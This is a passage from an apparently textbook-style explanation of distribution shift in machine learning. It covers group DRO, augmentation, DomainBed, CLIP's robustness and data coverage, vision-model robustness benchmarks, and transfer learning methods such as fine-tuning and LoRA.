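After full training, a large network fits nearly every training example in every group, so even the worst group's training loss is close to zero and group DRO can barely reduce it. Stopping training early, or strongly penalising large weights in the two image tasks, prevents the network from memorising the rare examples, so it must learn features that work for them. With early stopping, group DRO's average accuracy was at most three points below ERM's.

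### Creating new domains

Developers can also create varied data through data augmentation, which alters training inputs but keeps their labels, for example by cropping, flipping or recolouring pictures. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe it as removing features, since a model cannot rely on something that varies at random. Recolouring the digits at random would make colour useless, and the network trained on grey digits beat IRM. But to choose the alterations, developers must already know or guess which features are misleading.

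A badly chosen alteration can make the labels wrong. If an engineer stretches a vibration record by half, the 162 impacts per second from an inner-ring fault become 108, which indicates an outer-ring fault at the original shaft speed. The engineer must therefore change the recorded speed to match. Augmentation can also fail to reproduce the variation that occurs in practice. For example, training on heavily altered pictures did not help ResNet-50 handle physical changes in light and exposure.

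Randomised simulation, which roboticists call domain randomisation, varies a whole simulated scene. Before each practice run, the simulator draws new values for properties such as lighting, surface texture, friction and camera angle. The hope is that the real world falls within the range of these values. If the camera's tilt varies from run to run, a policy may learn to infer it from the picture, perhaps from the edges of the table. If the tilt cannot be inferred from the picture, the policy can only learn a compromise between the different tilts. Randomisation also does not cover anything that the simulator leaves out.

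### DomainBed

By 2020 researchers had published dozens of methods, but had tested them with different networks, datasets and ways of tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare them under the same conditions. Its seven datasets were coloured digits, rotated digits and five collections of pictures, including PACS and a set of wildlife-camera images. For each dataset, they hid one domain at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the hidden one.

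They compared nine algorithms: ERM, IRM, group DRO with domains as groups, four alignment methods, one method that blends examples from two domains, and one that treats some training domains as new during training. They tried 20 random hyperparameter settings per algorithm for each held-out domain. They repeated the study three times and trained 45,900 networks in all.

They also used three rules for choosing the final model from the 20 candidates. The table gives accuracy on the hidden domains.

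| Rule for choosing the model | ERM, all datasets | Best other method, all datasets | ERM, coloured digits | IRM, coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New images from the training domains | 67.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training domain held out in turn | 63.8% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Images from the hidden domain | 68.9% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

No method beat the average accuracy of ordinary training (ERM) by more than one point under any rule. With the first rule, ERM also beat the best published results on four datasets. On PACS, for example, it scored 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the best published result. For the five picture collections, the researchers fine-tuned a large ResNet-50 and used strong augmentation, and they suspect that both contributed to ERM's strong performance.

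ERM has remained hard to beat. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) lists several studies that reached this conclusion, including one from 2025 in which ERM++, a better-tuned version of ERM, outperformed recent specialised methods on DomainBed. Researchers still use the benchmark's procedure. For example, *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) tests a new method on five of its datasets, using a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

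### Choosing a model without target data

The coloured digits show why the choice of model matters. Suppose one of the 20 candidate models classifies digits by colour and another by shape. On new images from the two original training domains, the colour model scores 85% and the shape model 75%, so the developer keeps the colour model. The developer would keep the shape model if the comparison used images from the original test domain, where the colour model scores only 10% and the shape model still scores 75%. IRM's accuracy was 18 points higher when the final model was chosen using images from the hidden domain, but a developer without target data cannot choose this way. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore regard a method as incomplete if it does not specify how to choose the final model.

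In DomainBed, holding out whole training domains for validation gave worse results, even though it seems closer to the real task. The coloured-digits dataset accounts for about 2.5 of the 3.2 points that ERM lost on average. It has only three domains, so using one as the target and another for validation leaves only one for training.

Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, defend this rule with a bound on the error in new domains. They assume that the training domains and the target are random draws from one distribution over domains. With n training domains, m examples in each and a loss between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ:

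expected loss in new domains ≤ training loss + 2R_mn + 2R_n + 3√(ln(2/δ)/2mn) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/2n).

The R terms measure how well the class of models can fit random labels, given mn or n examples. For δ = 0.05, the last term alone is 2.35 with three domains, so the bound is uninformative. The term falls to 0.41 with 100 domains and drops below 0.1 only with about 1,660. More examples from the same domains do not reduce it.

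The bound suggests that a model for new domains should be simpler than one for familiar domains. Li and colleagues recommend ERM with stronger regularisation, tuned on held-out domains. They conjecture that the success of specialised methods depends largely on how much they restrict the model, whatever their stated purpose. Their clearest experiments use linear models on top of pretrained features, because the complexity of a deep network is hard to control.

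They also prove that as the number of domains grows, ERM approaches the model in its class that performs best on average over domains. That model need not be invariant. If cows stand on grass in nearly all of a thousand domains, it may still use the grass and fail in the few where cows stand on sand. Salaudeen and Koyejo likewise warn that an average over domains can hide poor accuracy in the worst one.

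### Shifts that suit these methods

DomainBed results may be weak evidence about methods designed to remove shortcuts. Except in coloured digits, its domains change how the pictures look but probably not how the label depends on the picture. A giraffe is labelled a giraffe in every style, so there may be no single misleading cue for IRM to remove. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves ask why a network trained on photographs should recognise cartoons, when labelling a few cartoons would be easier.

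*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) offers a theory of when removal works. It measures diversity by γ, which is roughly how much the misleading features' relation to the label differs between domains. In a linear model with bell-curve noise, the number of examples needed per domain is proportional to

k(d − k) / (Eγ²),

where k of the d feature dimensions are stable and E is the number of domains. Doubling the number of domains halves the requirement, and doubling γ cuts it to a quarter, so a few very different plants can be worth more than many similar ones. If γ is zero in this model, no amount of data is enough.

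The paper also proves, assuming a related problem is hard to solve, that sometimes the data contain enough information, yet no fast algorithm can extract it. In simulations, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as trying every combination of features.

On real pictures, the researchers compared worst-group accuracy in settings of low and high diversity.

| Dataset | Diversity | ERM | IRM | Group DRO |
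|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Low | 54% | 61% | not tested |
| Coloured digits | High | 76% | 84% | not tested |
| CelebA | Low | 76% | 82% | 85% |
| CelebA | High | 89% | 90% | 91% |
| Waterbirds | Low | 68% | 74% | 79% |
| Waterbirds | High | 84% | 86% | 87% |

Under "high diversity", Group DRO's lead over ERM shrank from 9 points to 2 on CelebA and from 11 to 3 on Waterbirds. On these two datasets, high diversity meant removing the shortcut's shared bias, which would help ERM even without any comparison between domains. The smaller leads therefore may not show that diverse domains bring ordinary training close to an invariant solution. On coloured digits, where the researchers varied the difference between domains directly, IRM's lead did not shrink. It was already 7 points at γ = 0, when the domains did not differ in how colour related to the label, so comparing domains cannot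 explain it. The extra regularisation that Li and colleagues describe might.

The paper recommends calculating each feature's correlation with the label in every domain, and checking how much it varies, before blaming the algorithm. In the original coloured digits, the correlation for colour is 0.6 in one domain and 0.8 in the other, while for shape it is 0.5 in both. If no feature's correlation varies much, collecting data from more varied domains will usually help more than adding examples from similar ones.

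### Correcting a shortcut with very few counterexamples

Most tests of group DRO and similar methods give them hundreds of examples that contradict the shortcut. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tried five correction methods with far fewer. In most of their tests, the 800 training images included only eight from each rare group, and the 200 validation images included only two from each. They trained a ResNet-18 by ERM, then applied each method to it, providing correct group labels to the methods that need them. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four groups for three of the methods in five of the nine tests.

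| Task | Shortcut | Uncorrected | New last layer | Group DRO | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Background brightness | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 94.5% |
| Smiling | Watermark | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | Gender | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 79.1% |
| Tumour in tissue | Hospital's colour cast | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 78.7% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles | Follicle size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 83.9% |

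Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) augments the training data to target the network's own mistakes. A generative model alters each image until the network's prediction changes, and a teacher judges whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, the alteration affected only a misleading feature, and the altered image is added to the training set with its original label. CFKD had the highest average in six of the nine tests, but did not help in a second version of the tumour task. It also had the advantage of a teacher network trained on balanced data, which stood in for a human expert.

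The other methods need group labels. Delzer and Bender also tried to produce these labels with a tool that clusters heat maps of the network's decisions. The labels were nearly perfect for the squares but unusable in four of the nine tests. In the smiling task, only 20% of the labels in one rare group were correct.

Choosing the final model was again unreliable. Measured accuracy on a rare group with two validation images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. In the tumour task, the uncorrected network correctly classified 99% of all validation images but only 55.3% of a balanced test set. Some methods scored higher with the faulty group labels than with the correct ones, which Delzer and Bender attribute mainly to the tiny validation groups.

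## Whether broad pretraining generalises or covers more cases

Many developers now start from a model pretrained on hundreds of millions of web images, and such models often keep their accuracy under shifts that made earlier models much less accurate. The two main explanations are generalisation and coverage. A model generalises if training on varied data gives it features that also work in domains it has never seen. Coverage means that the training data already include the test domains, such as sketches.

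The difference matters in settings that are missing from web data, such as images from a new kind of sensor. If models withstand shifts mainly by generalising, they should do fairly well there, but if they rely mainly on coverage, somebody has to collect examples from those settings. Researchers can test which explanation is right by retraining a model without one domain and testing it on that domain, or by testing a model on newly created images unlike anything online.

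### How CLIP learns from captions

Most of the evidence concerns CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million internet images, each with its accompanying text. CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding.

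1. The networks compute embeddings for a batch of N images and their N captions.
2. The method calculates the similarity s between every image and every caption, as the cosine of the angle between their embeddings.
3. For each image, it gives every caption a probability proportional to e^(s/T), where T is a number learned in training, and computes cross-entropy with the true caption as the correct label.
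4. It does the same for each caption across all the images, and averages the two losses.

Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.3 to its own caption and 0.2 and 0.1 to two others. With T = 0.07, its starting value, the true caption gets a probability of 77%. CLIP's task was much harder because each batch contained 32,768 pairs.

To classify a picture, a developer writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the description whose embedding is most similar to the picture's. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the classes. On ImageNet, zero-shot CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, which was trained on 1.28 million labelled images.

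### Which part of the training makes CLIP robust

CLIP models lose about 6 percentage points of accuracy on the rebuilt ImageNet test set, half as much as most ImageNet models. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) examined five possible causes of this smaller loss. They measured effective robustness, a model's accuracy on shifted data beyond what its ordinary accuracy predicts.

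| Possible cause | Evidence | Effect on robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of images | Earlier tests with random subsets of the training data | None |
| Captions during training | Training with captions or with class labels on the same 463,622 ImageNet pictures | Little or none |
| Wording of the class descriptions | More than 100 tests with different wordings | No real gain |
| Loss that compares pairs | Other methods with such a loss, trained on ImageNet | Little or none |
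| Which images the data contain | Training on YFCC, a Flickr collection, instead of ImageNet | Large |

Fang and colleagues also pretrained a network on the 15 million YFCC images without their captions, then fine-tuned it on 1.7 million of those images, which they had labelled by searching the captions for class names. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted test sets, close to the 37.9% and 19.9% of a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions. Captions still help indirectly, because they let developers use varied images that nobody has labelled.

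These results show that the data is the main cause, but they are consistent with both explanations. A model trained on a varied collection may learn better features, or the collection may simply include the kinds of image in the test sets.

### Removing near-duplicates, then whole domains

Copies of test images are the most obvious form of coverage. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, for pictures resembling those in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings. They found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the sketches in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified up to 69% of the duplicated sketches, but 35% of those without a similar counterpart.

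For each test image, the researchers then found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that resembled the test image more closely than that picture did. When they retrained CLIP on the remaining images, its accuracy fell only slightly, which seemed to suggest that broad pretraining generalises.

However, the method removed only images that closely resembled a test image. A pencil drawing of a kettle may not resemble any of the test sketches, but the network can still learn from it what pencil drawings look like. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues therefore tried to remove all renditions, meaning drawings, paintings, clip art and similar images (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024).

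They labelled 19,000 random LAION images and 12,000 test images as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by whether the image kept fine texture. They used 13,000 of the LAION labels to train classifiers that sort images by domain, and kept only images classified with very high confidence. At this confidence threshold, 98% of the images selected from held-out data were labelled correctly. They obtained 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions from about 200 million LAION images. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which mixed the two domains.

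The classifiers also showed that the earlier experiment had missed many renditions. Renditions made up at least 7.9% of the images before the near-duplicates were removed and at least 6.4% afterwards, which is more than 11 million images.

The researchers then trained the same type of CLIP model from scratch on different sets of 57 million images. The table shows average accuracy on the cleaned test sets.

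| Training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web sample | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 41 million natural images and 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

CLIP trained without renditions lost more than half its accuracy on them but none on natural images. The missing renditions alone are enough to explain the gap. The random sample also contained ambiguous images, such as collages, but models trained on the two mixtures, which left these out, scored just as well.

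Coverage therefore accounts for much, but not all, of CLIP's accuracy on renditions. The model trained on the natural set scored 17.8%, far above chance on test sets with hundreds of classes. Some of that accuracy may come from renditions left in the natural set by mistake, since a 2% error rate would leave about a million wrongly sorted images there. Models trained on more natural images also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy, so natural images made renditions easier to learn.

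The gap between natural and random training data was about as large with 4 million images as with 57 million. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the gap to persist at larger scales, but current models train on billions of images, far beyond the range tested.

### New combinations of class and domain

New combinations of familiar classes and domains fall between a familiar domain and a completely new one. For example, a model may have seen photographs of cats and dogs and sketches of cats, but no sketches of dogs. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, trained CLIP models on photographs of every class plus chosen sets of clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and "quickdraw" images (very simple line drawings). They tested every model on sketches of the same classes. "Other styles" in the table means all non-photographic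 domains except sketches.

| Sketches in the training data | Accuracy without other styles | Accuracy with other styles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 30.1% |
| Some of the possible answers, but not the tested classes | 19.2% | 28.1% |
| Only classes that are not possible answers | 27.1% | 36.9% |
| The tested classes too | not reported | 44.3% |

Training on other styles raised accuracy on sketches by 10.6 points even when the model had seen no sketches. This is evidence of generalisation to a new domain, although clip art and simple line drawings have much in common with sketches. The model was still 14 points less accurate than one trained on sketches of the tested classes.

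Adding sketches of some classes did not help with the others. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model learned a shortcut, which was to classify any sketch as one of the classes it had seen as sketches. When they replaced those sketches with sketches of classes that were not possible answers in the test, accuracy rose by about 8 or 9 points. The shortcut may have remained, but it could no longer lead to a wrong answer.

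The model barely generalised to quickdraw images, which are line drawings. It recognised 50.7% of drawings from classes it had seen in this style, but only 1.7% from classes it had seen in every style except this one. Captions that never mentioned the style did not help. They brought the final embeddings of the drawings closer to those of other images, but the network's intermediate layers still processed the drawings with largely separate features, so training on photographs of a class did little to help the model recognise line drawings of it when it had seen none in training.

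These results may also explain why deleting near-duplicates had so little effect. The remaining data contained many drawings and many photographs of the tested classes, and CLIP could combine the two. Kempf and colleagues consider this explanation likely but not established. Their training sets were also much smaller than LAION, with base collections of up to about 10 million images.

Kempf and colleagues differ slightly from Fang and colleagues on the role of captions. They found that ordinary classifiers also gained from training on varied domains, but CLIP was consistently more accurate on unseen domains. They think its richer captions may be the reason.

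### Distortions that the web does not contain

ImageNet-C, the set of digitally corrupted ImageNet pictures described earlier, has a similar coverage problem. Noise, blur, fog and compression are common in web images, so a high score no longer shows that a model can handle something new. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, designed six artificial distortions that are unlikely to occur online:

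- **Mosaic:** small pictures of matching colour replace the tiles of the image.
- **Vertical lines:** short coloured strokes replace the image.
- **Glitch:** parts of the image and its colour channels move sideways.
- **Checkerboard:** neighbouring squares become much lighter or darker.
- **Shapes:** circles, stars and other figures cover the image.
- **Stickers:** patches of other photographs cover the image.

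Each distortion had five strengths. The task was to choose among 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair. The researchers tested 58 models and 19 people, who completed 11,400 trials in a darkened laboratory. Participants saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to answer. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five strengths. EVA had the highest overall score of the models.

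| Distortion | EVA | GPT-4o | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 48.8% | 42.8% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Vertical lines | 53.6% | 45.4% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Glitch | 70.8% | 65.1% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Checkerboard | 97.2% | 80.1% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| Shapes | 81.0% | 54.2% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Stickers | 53.4% | 36.5% | 35.7% | 29.1% |
| All six | 67.5% | 54.1% | 55.2% | 47.0% |

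EVA's lead came entirely from the checkerboard, shapes and stickers. On the other three distortions, the best person outperformed EVA, though another model narrowly beat the best person on vertical lines. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9% overall. Only a few years earlier, people had easily beaten the best models on distorted images.

The best models may not recognise covered objects the way people do. At the highest strength, the stickers hid about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that some models used the visible background. People and models also tended to make different mistakes. EVA's pretraining included predicting hidden parts of images, which may have prepared it for covered objects. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because a BEiT v2 model, also pretrained on partly hidden images, scored 43.8% with stickers and only 11.8% with shapes.

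### Whether the two results conflict

LAION-C seems to support generalisation, while the experiment with natural images supports coverage. In the natural-image experiment, Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared CLIP models that differed only in their training images. Li and colleagues, however, used LAION-C to compare models with people, and their models also differed in size, architecture and training method, so LAION-C does not show how much web data contributed to the high scores.

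A model can beat people on a distortion and still lose much of its accuracy. One large model, pretrained on LAION, did well by human standards on distorted pictures from the 16 classes, but its average accuracy on them was about 57%, compared with 99.8% on undistorted ones. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on other pictures with the same distortions, its average rose by about 30 points, to about 88%.

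The shifts differ too. A distorted photograph may still have recognisable patches of fur or metal, while a line drawing has no such texture. The two results are compatible if broad training helps somewhat with new conditions but training on those conditions helps much more.

### Current multimodal models

Newer models that answer questions about images have uneven strengths. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 openly available models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families on images altered in 49 ways, most of them at three levels of severity, for a total of 133 settings. The table shows the average drop in accuracy for nine of the models on 869 questions from MMBench, a test of visual understanding on which they scored 85–91% with unaltered images.

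| Alteration | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strong darkening | 1.6 points |
| Removing colour | 3.2 points |
| Mirroring left to right | 6.9 points |
| Mild glass blur, which distorts fine detail | 8.1 points |
| Inverting colours | 10.1 points |
| Flipping top to bottom | 10.3 points |

Each model lost between 26 and 34 points in its worst setting, and the most damaging alterations mainly resampled or warped the image. Larger models were not reliably more robust. Losses were smaller on MMMU-Pro, a test of specialist knowledge and reasoning, but that test depends less on the images. Removing them lowered scores by only about 12 points, compared with 47 on MMBench.

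The pattern partly fits the coverage explanation, since dark and compressed photographs are common online and upside-down ones are rare. Another explanation, from Saxena and colleagues, is that most of these models divide an image into patches, and warping or resampling disrupts the patterns within them. They did not examine the training data, so their results cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Some of the loss from flipping may also be unavoidable, because flipping an image makes text harder to read and can change the correct answer to a question about left and right.

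### How many examples a concept needs

Coverage is also a matter of degree. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five pretraining collections, using both the captions and a network that tags images. They compared the counts with the performance of 34 models, of which ten were CLIP models and the rest generated images. On average, accuracy followed

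accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(number of examples),

where a and b depend on the model and the task. Each tenfold increase in examples therefore adds the same number of points. If going from 1,000 to 10,000 pictures of a concept adds 8 points, for example, the next 8 points require 90,000 more pictures.

The trend remained after the researchers removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test sets, and it also appeared in models trained only on artificial images. But the trend is a correlation, and rare concepts may be harder to recognise for other reasons. A wormsnake, for instance, is easy to confuse with other snakes.

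More than two-thirds of the concepts were very rare in the collections. Combining collections may not help much, because the same concepts tend to be rare in all of them. The researchers gathered 130,000 pictures of 290 rare concepts, including eggnog and the wormsnake, and tested 40 CLIP models on them. The models scored up to 20 points lower on these pictures than on ImageNet. The gap was smaller for the larger models, which gained about 1.6 points on rare concepts for each point gained on ImageNet.

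### Which failures pretraining can repair

Most developers fine-tune a pretrained model on their own data, which may have gaps or misleading patterns. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) argues that pretraining helps with the gaps but not the misleading patterns. It distinguishes shifts that bring new kinds of input, such as photographs taken at night, from shifts that only change how often familiar inputs occur.

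A fault detector with two weights shows what pretraining can and cannot fix. Its score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ measures vibration and x₂ is a feature that is always zero at low load. If all the fine-tuning records come from low load, the gradient for w₂, which is proportional to x₂, is always zero. Fine-tuning therefore leaves w₂ at its pretrained value, which may be a good one if the pretraining data included high loads. But w₁ ends up at the value that best fits the fine-tuning records, wherever it started, so pretraining cannot correct a misleading pattern in those records.

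Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove this in general for logistic regression, a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy, if the loss has a minimum. The final weights are the sum of a part that depends only on the fine-tuning data and the part of the starting weights perpendicular to all the fine-tuning inputs. Deep networks do not meet these conditions, so the researchers also ran experiments.

They altered ImageNet in four ways and fine-tuned pretrained networks on each version. Pretraining gave substantial effective robustness when the test images had an unfamiliar tint or were upside down. It gave almost none when a tint predicted the class in training but not in testing, or when only the class frequencies changed. Among 55 pretrained models fine-tuned on ordinary ImageNet, some did much better on sketches than their ImageNet accuracy predicted, but none gained more than 1.8 points on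 the rebuilt ImageNet test set. CLIP had a larger advantage on that test set, but those models were not fine-tuned, and fine-tuning can reduce robustness, as the next section describes.

The rule has exceptions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite work on language models suggesting that pretraining can help against a shortcut if the fine-tuning data include a few counterexamples, because a pretrained model learns more from each counterexample.

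Pretraining can also complement methods that reduce a model's reliance on shortcuts. On satellite images from later years, pretraining and last-layer retraining on balanced groups each corrected mostly different errors. Combining them corrected most of the errors that either method corrected alone.

Pretraining can also reduce how much unbiased data a developer needs. In CelebA, a model can use gender as a shortcut for predicting hair colour, since 24% of women but only 2% of men are blond. Cohen-Wang and colleagues made a set of 64 pictures, all of women, by pairing real photographs with copies that differed only in hair colour. A CLIP model fine-tuned on these 64 pictures was accurate overall and much more robust than one fine-tuned on all of CelebA. Networks trained from scratch on such pairs were also robust, but needed many more pictures to reach similar accuracy.

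## Reusing learned features for a new task

The fault detector has the same task at a second plant, though its domain changes. Identifying which part is failing is a new task, so the engineers must label some records by part and train at least a new last layer. The layers below it may still help, since features that respond to regularly spaced impacts are useful for both tasks.

### Measuring transfer

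Transfer is the advantage of a reused network over one trained from scratch on the new task. Researchers can measure it as the extra accuracy from the same number of labels, or as the number of labels saved to reach the same accuracy. Suppose that with 500 labelled records, a reused network reaches 88% accuracy and a new network reaches 80%, and that the new network needs 2,000 records to reach 88%. Transfer then adds 8 percentage points of accuracy at 500 labels, or saves 1,500 labels at 88% accuracy. The advantage usually shrinks as labels become plentiful.

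Reuse also saves training time. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, trained the Inception v4 network on 12 image datasets, with and without ImageNet pretraining. The pretrained network came close to its best accuracy in about a seventeenth as many steps as the network without pretraining. That figure excludes the pretraining steps, but developers can reuse one pretrained network for many tasks.

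### Three ways to reuse a network

The way to reuse learned features that takes the least computation is to keep the pretrained layers fixed, or frozen, and train only a new last layer on their features. Full fine-tuning adds a new last layer and trains every weight. It can adapt the features to the new task, but the developer has to store a complete new network for each task.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights and trains small additions to them. If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W₀, the adapted layer computes

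W₀x + BAx,

where only A and B change during training. For a matrix with d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. GPT-3, a 2020 language model, has matrices with 12,288 rows and columns, or about 151 million weights each. With r = 4, A and B together have 98,304. B starts at zero, so the adapted network initially behaves exactly like the original. After training, the developer can add BA to W₀, and the network runs as fast as before.

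*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reduced the storage for each adapted version of GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. On eight language tasks, a smaller model, RoBERTa, averaged 87.2 when LoRA trained 0.3 million weights and 86.4 when full fine-tuning trained all 125 million. A single task accounts for that entire lead, and the full fine-tuning scores came from earlier papers, so the two methods probably performed about equally well.

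### Which layers transfer

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues measured transfer layer by layer. They randomly split ImageNet's 1,000 classes in half and trained an eight-layer network on each half. They then copied the first n layers of one network, froze them, and trained new upper layers on the other half of the classes.

As a control, they also copied layers from a network trained on the same half. The task is the same in that case, so any loss of accuracy must come from splitting the network.

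The first two layers, which detect simple patterns such as edges and patches of colour, transferred almost perfectly. Accuracy fell slightly with three copied layers and more with four to seven. There were two causes:

- **Layers that had adapted to each other.** The control networks also lost accuracy when the split fell in the middle, especially after the fourth or fifth layer. Neighbouring layers had learned to work together, and new upper layers could not relearn the combination on their own.
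- **Specialised upper layers.** With six or seven copied layers, the control networks recovered almost completely, but the transferred networks did not. Most of their loss came from features that suited the original classes better than the new ones.

The specialisation matters more when the tasks differ. When one half contained man-made objects and the other natural ones, copying seven layers lowered accuracy by about 25 points, compared with 8 for the random halves. The copied features were still far better than random ones, with which accuracy fell almost to chance once three layers were frozen.

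Fine-tuning the copied layers removed the loss of accuracy. The resulting networks were on average 1.6 percentage points more accurate than networks trained from scratch, even though the new task had about 645,000 training images. Longer training does not explain the gain, because the fine-tuned control networks trained for just as long and showed no such gain.

### Transfer between 26 vision tasks

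Yosinski and colleagues varied the classes, but every task was classification. *Taskonomy* (Zamir, Sax and colleagues, 2018) compared 26 vision tasks, including estimating depth, finding edges and classifying scenes. Its images showed the interiors of about 600 buildings, and each image had labels for every task, so differences in transfer could not come from differences in the images.

1. They trained a separate network for each task on 120,000 images.
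2. They froze the part of each network that computes the representation, and trained a small network to solve another task from it, using up to 16,000 images.
3. For each target task, they compared the sources in pairs, by the share of test images on which one gave a better result than the other, and combined these comparisons into one score per source.

The added network had to be small because a large one with plenty of data could learn the new task from almost any representation, so its success would be weak evidence about the source. The pairwise comparisons were necessary because depth errors and scene-classification errors have no common scale.

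Zamir and colleagues report two measures. Gain is the share of test images on which the transferred network beats one trained from scratch on the same small dataset. Quality is the share on which it beats a network trained on all 120,000 images. A transferred network with a gain of 90% and a quality of 40% would make good use of scarce labels, but the network trained on all the images would still do better on most test images.

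Zamir and colleagues found that transfer was not symmetric. Features learned for predicting surface normals, the directions in which surfaces face, worked better for predicting depth than depth features did for predicting normals, even though normals can be derived from depth by simple calculus. A mathematical relation between two tasks is therefore a poor guide to which network to reuse.

They used these measurements to choose sources, and could then solve ten tasks with about a third of the labels and nearly the same performance. Their ranking of sources also largely held for object classification on ImageNet and scene classification on another dataset, with rank correlations of 0.82 and 0.86. But the study took almost 48,000 hours of GPU time, so an engineer with one new task would probably try a few sources instead.

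The rankings also don't show which tasks to train together. *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?* (2019) found notable differences between the tasks that transfer well and those that benefit from joint training. It notes that Zamir and colleagues tested only each network's final representation, although two tasks may have more in common in the lower layers.

### From ImageNet to practical tasks

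For years, most developers of image models started from a network pretrained on ImageNet and assumed that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy would also do better on other tasks. Kornblith and colleagues found strong support for this assumption in a study of 16 networks. ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with average accuracy on 12 other datasets when the features were frozen, and 0.96 after fine-tuning.

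However, the pretrained features themselves sometimes helped very little. Inception v4 identified 93.3% of car models correctly with pretraining and 92.7% without. ImageNet contains more pictures of cars than the car dataset does, but it sorts them into only ten classes, while the car dataset has 196. Telling a sports car from a minivan may not require the details that distinguish one sports car from another.

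Those 12 datasets, like ImageNet, all came from the web. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) fine-tuned 19 networks on six datasets collected for practical purposes. The table shows the trend among networks with at least 70% ImageNet accuracy, with all scores out of 100.

| Task | Gain for each 10 points of ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
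| Locate proteins in microscope images | 2.9 points |
| Name animals in wildlife-camera images | 1.1 |
| Detect melanoma | 0.5 |
| Identify diseases of cassava leaves | 0.2 |
| Grade diabetic eye disease | 0.1 |
| Classify land use in satellite images | 0.0 |

The correlations were weak, between 0.05 and 0.44, so the exact gains are uncertain. On the satellite images, most networks were already more than 99% accurate, so they had little left to gain. That does not explain the result for eye disease, where altering the training images more heavily raised the score by about 3 points.

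By contrast, Miller and colleagues found that models with higher accuracy on the original data also tended to have higher accuracy on the shifted data. Their tests kept the same classes and used each model without further training. Fang and colleagues trained every model further on a new task, which may let a weaker network catch up with a stronger one.

When Fang and colleagues compared networks with the same architecture, pretraining on CLIP's much broader web data instead of ImageNet improved results only on the wildlife, protein and cassava images. But a larger CLIP model that accepts bigger images outperformed all the earlier networks.

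### Pretraining for medical images

Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Transfusion*, tested ImageNet pretraining on retinal photographs, where the signs of disease can be tiny red dots, and on chest X-rays. The table shows ResNet-50's AUROC for detecting diabetic eye disease.

| Training images | From scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 92.2% | 94.6% |
| 10,000 | 93.3% | 94.8% |
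| 50,000 | 95.3% | 95.7% |
| 100,000 | 95.9% | 96.0% |
| About 250,000 | 96.4% | 96.7% |

Pretraining raised ResNet-50's score by 2.4 points with 5,000 images but by only a fraction of a point with 50,000 or more. Part of the benefit came from compensating for an oversized network. With 5,000 images, a network about a third as large scored 93.6% when trained from scratch, well above ResNet-50 trained the same way, and pretraining added only 0.3 points.

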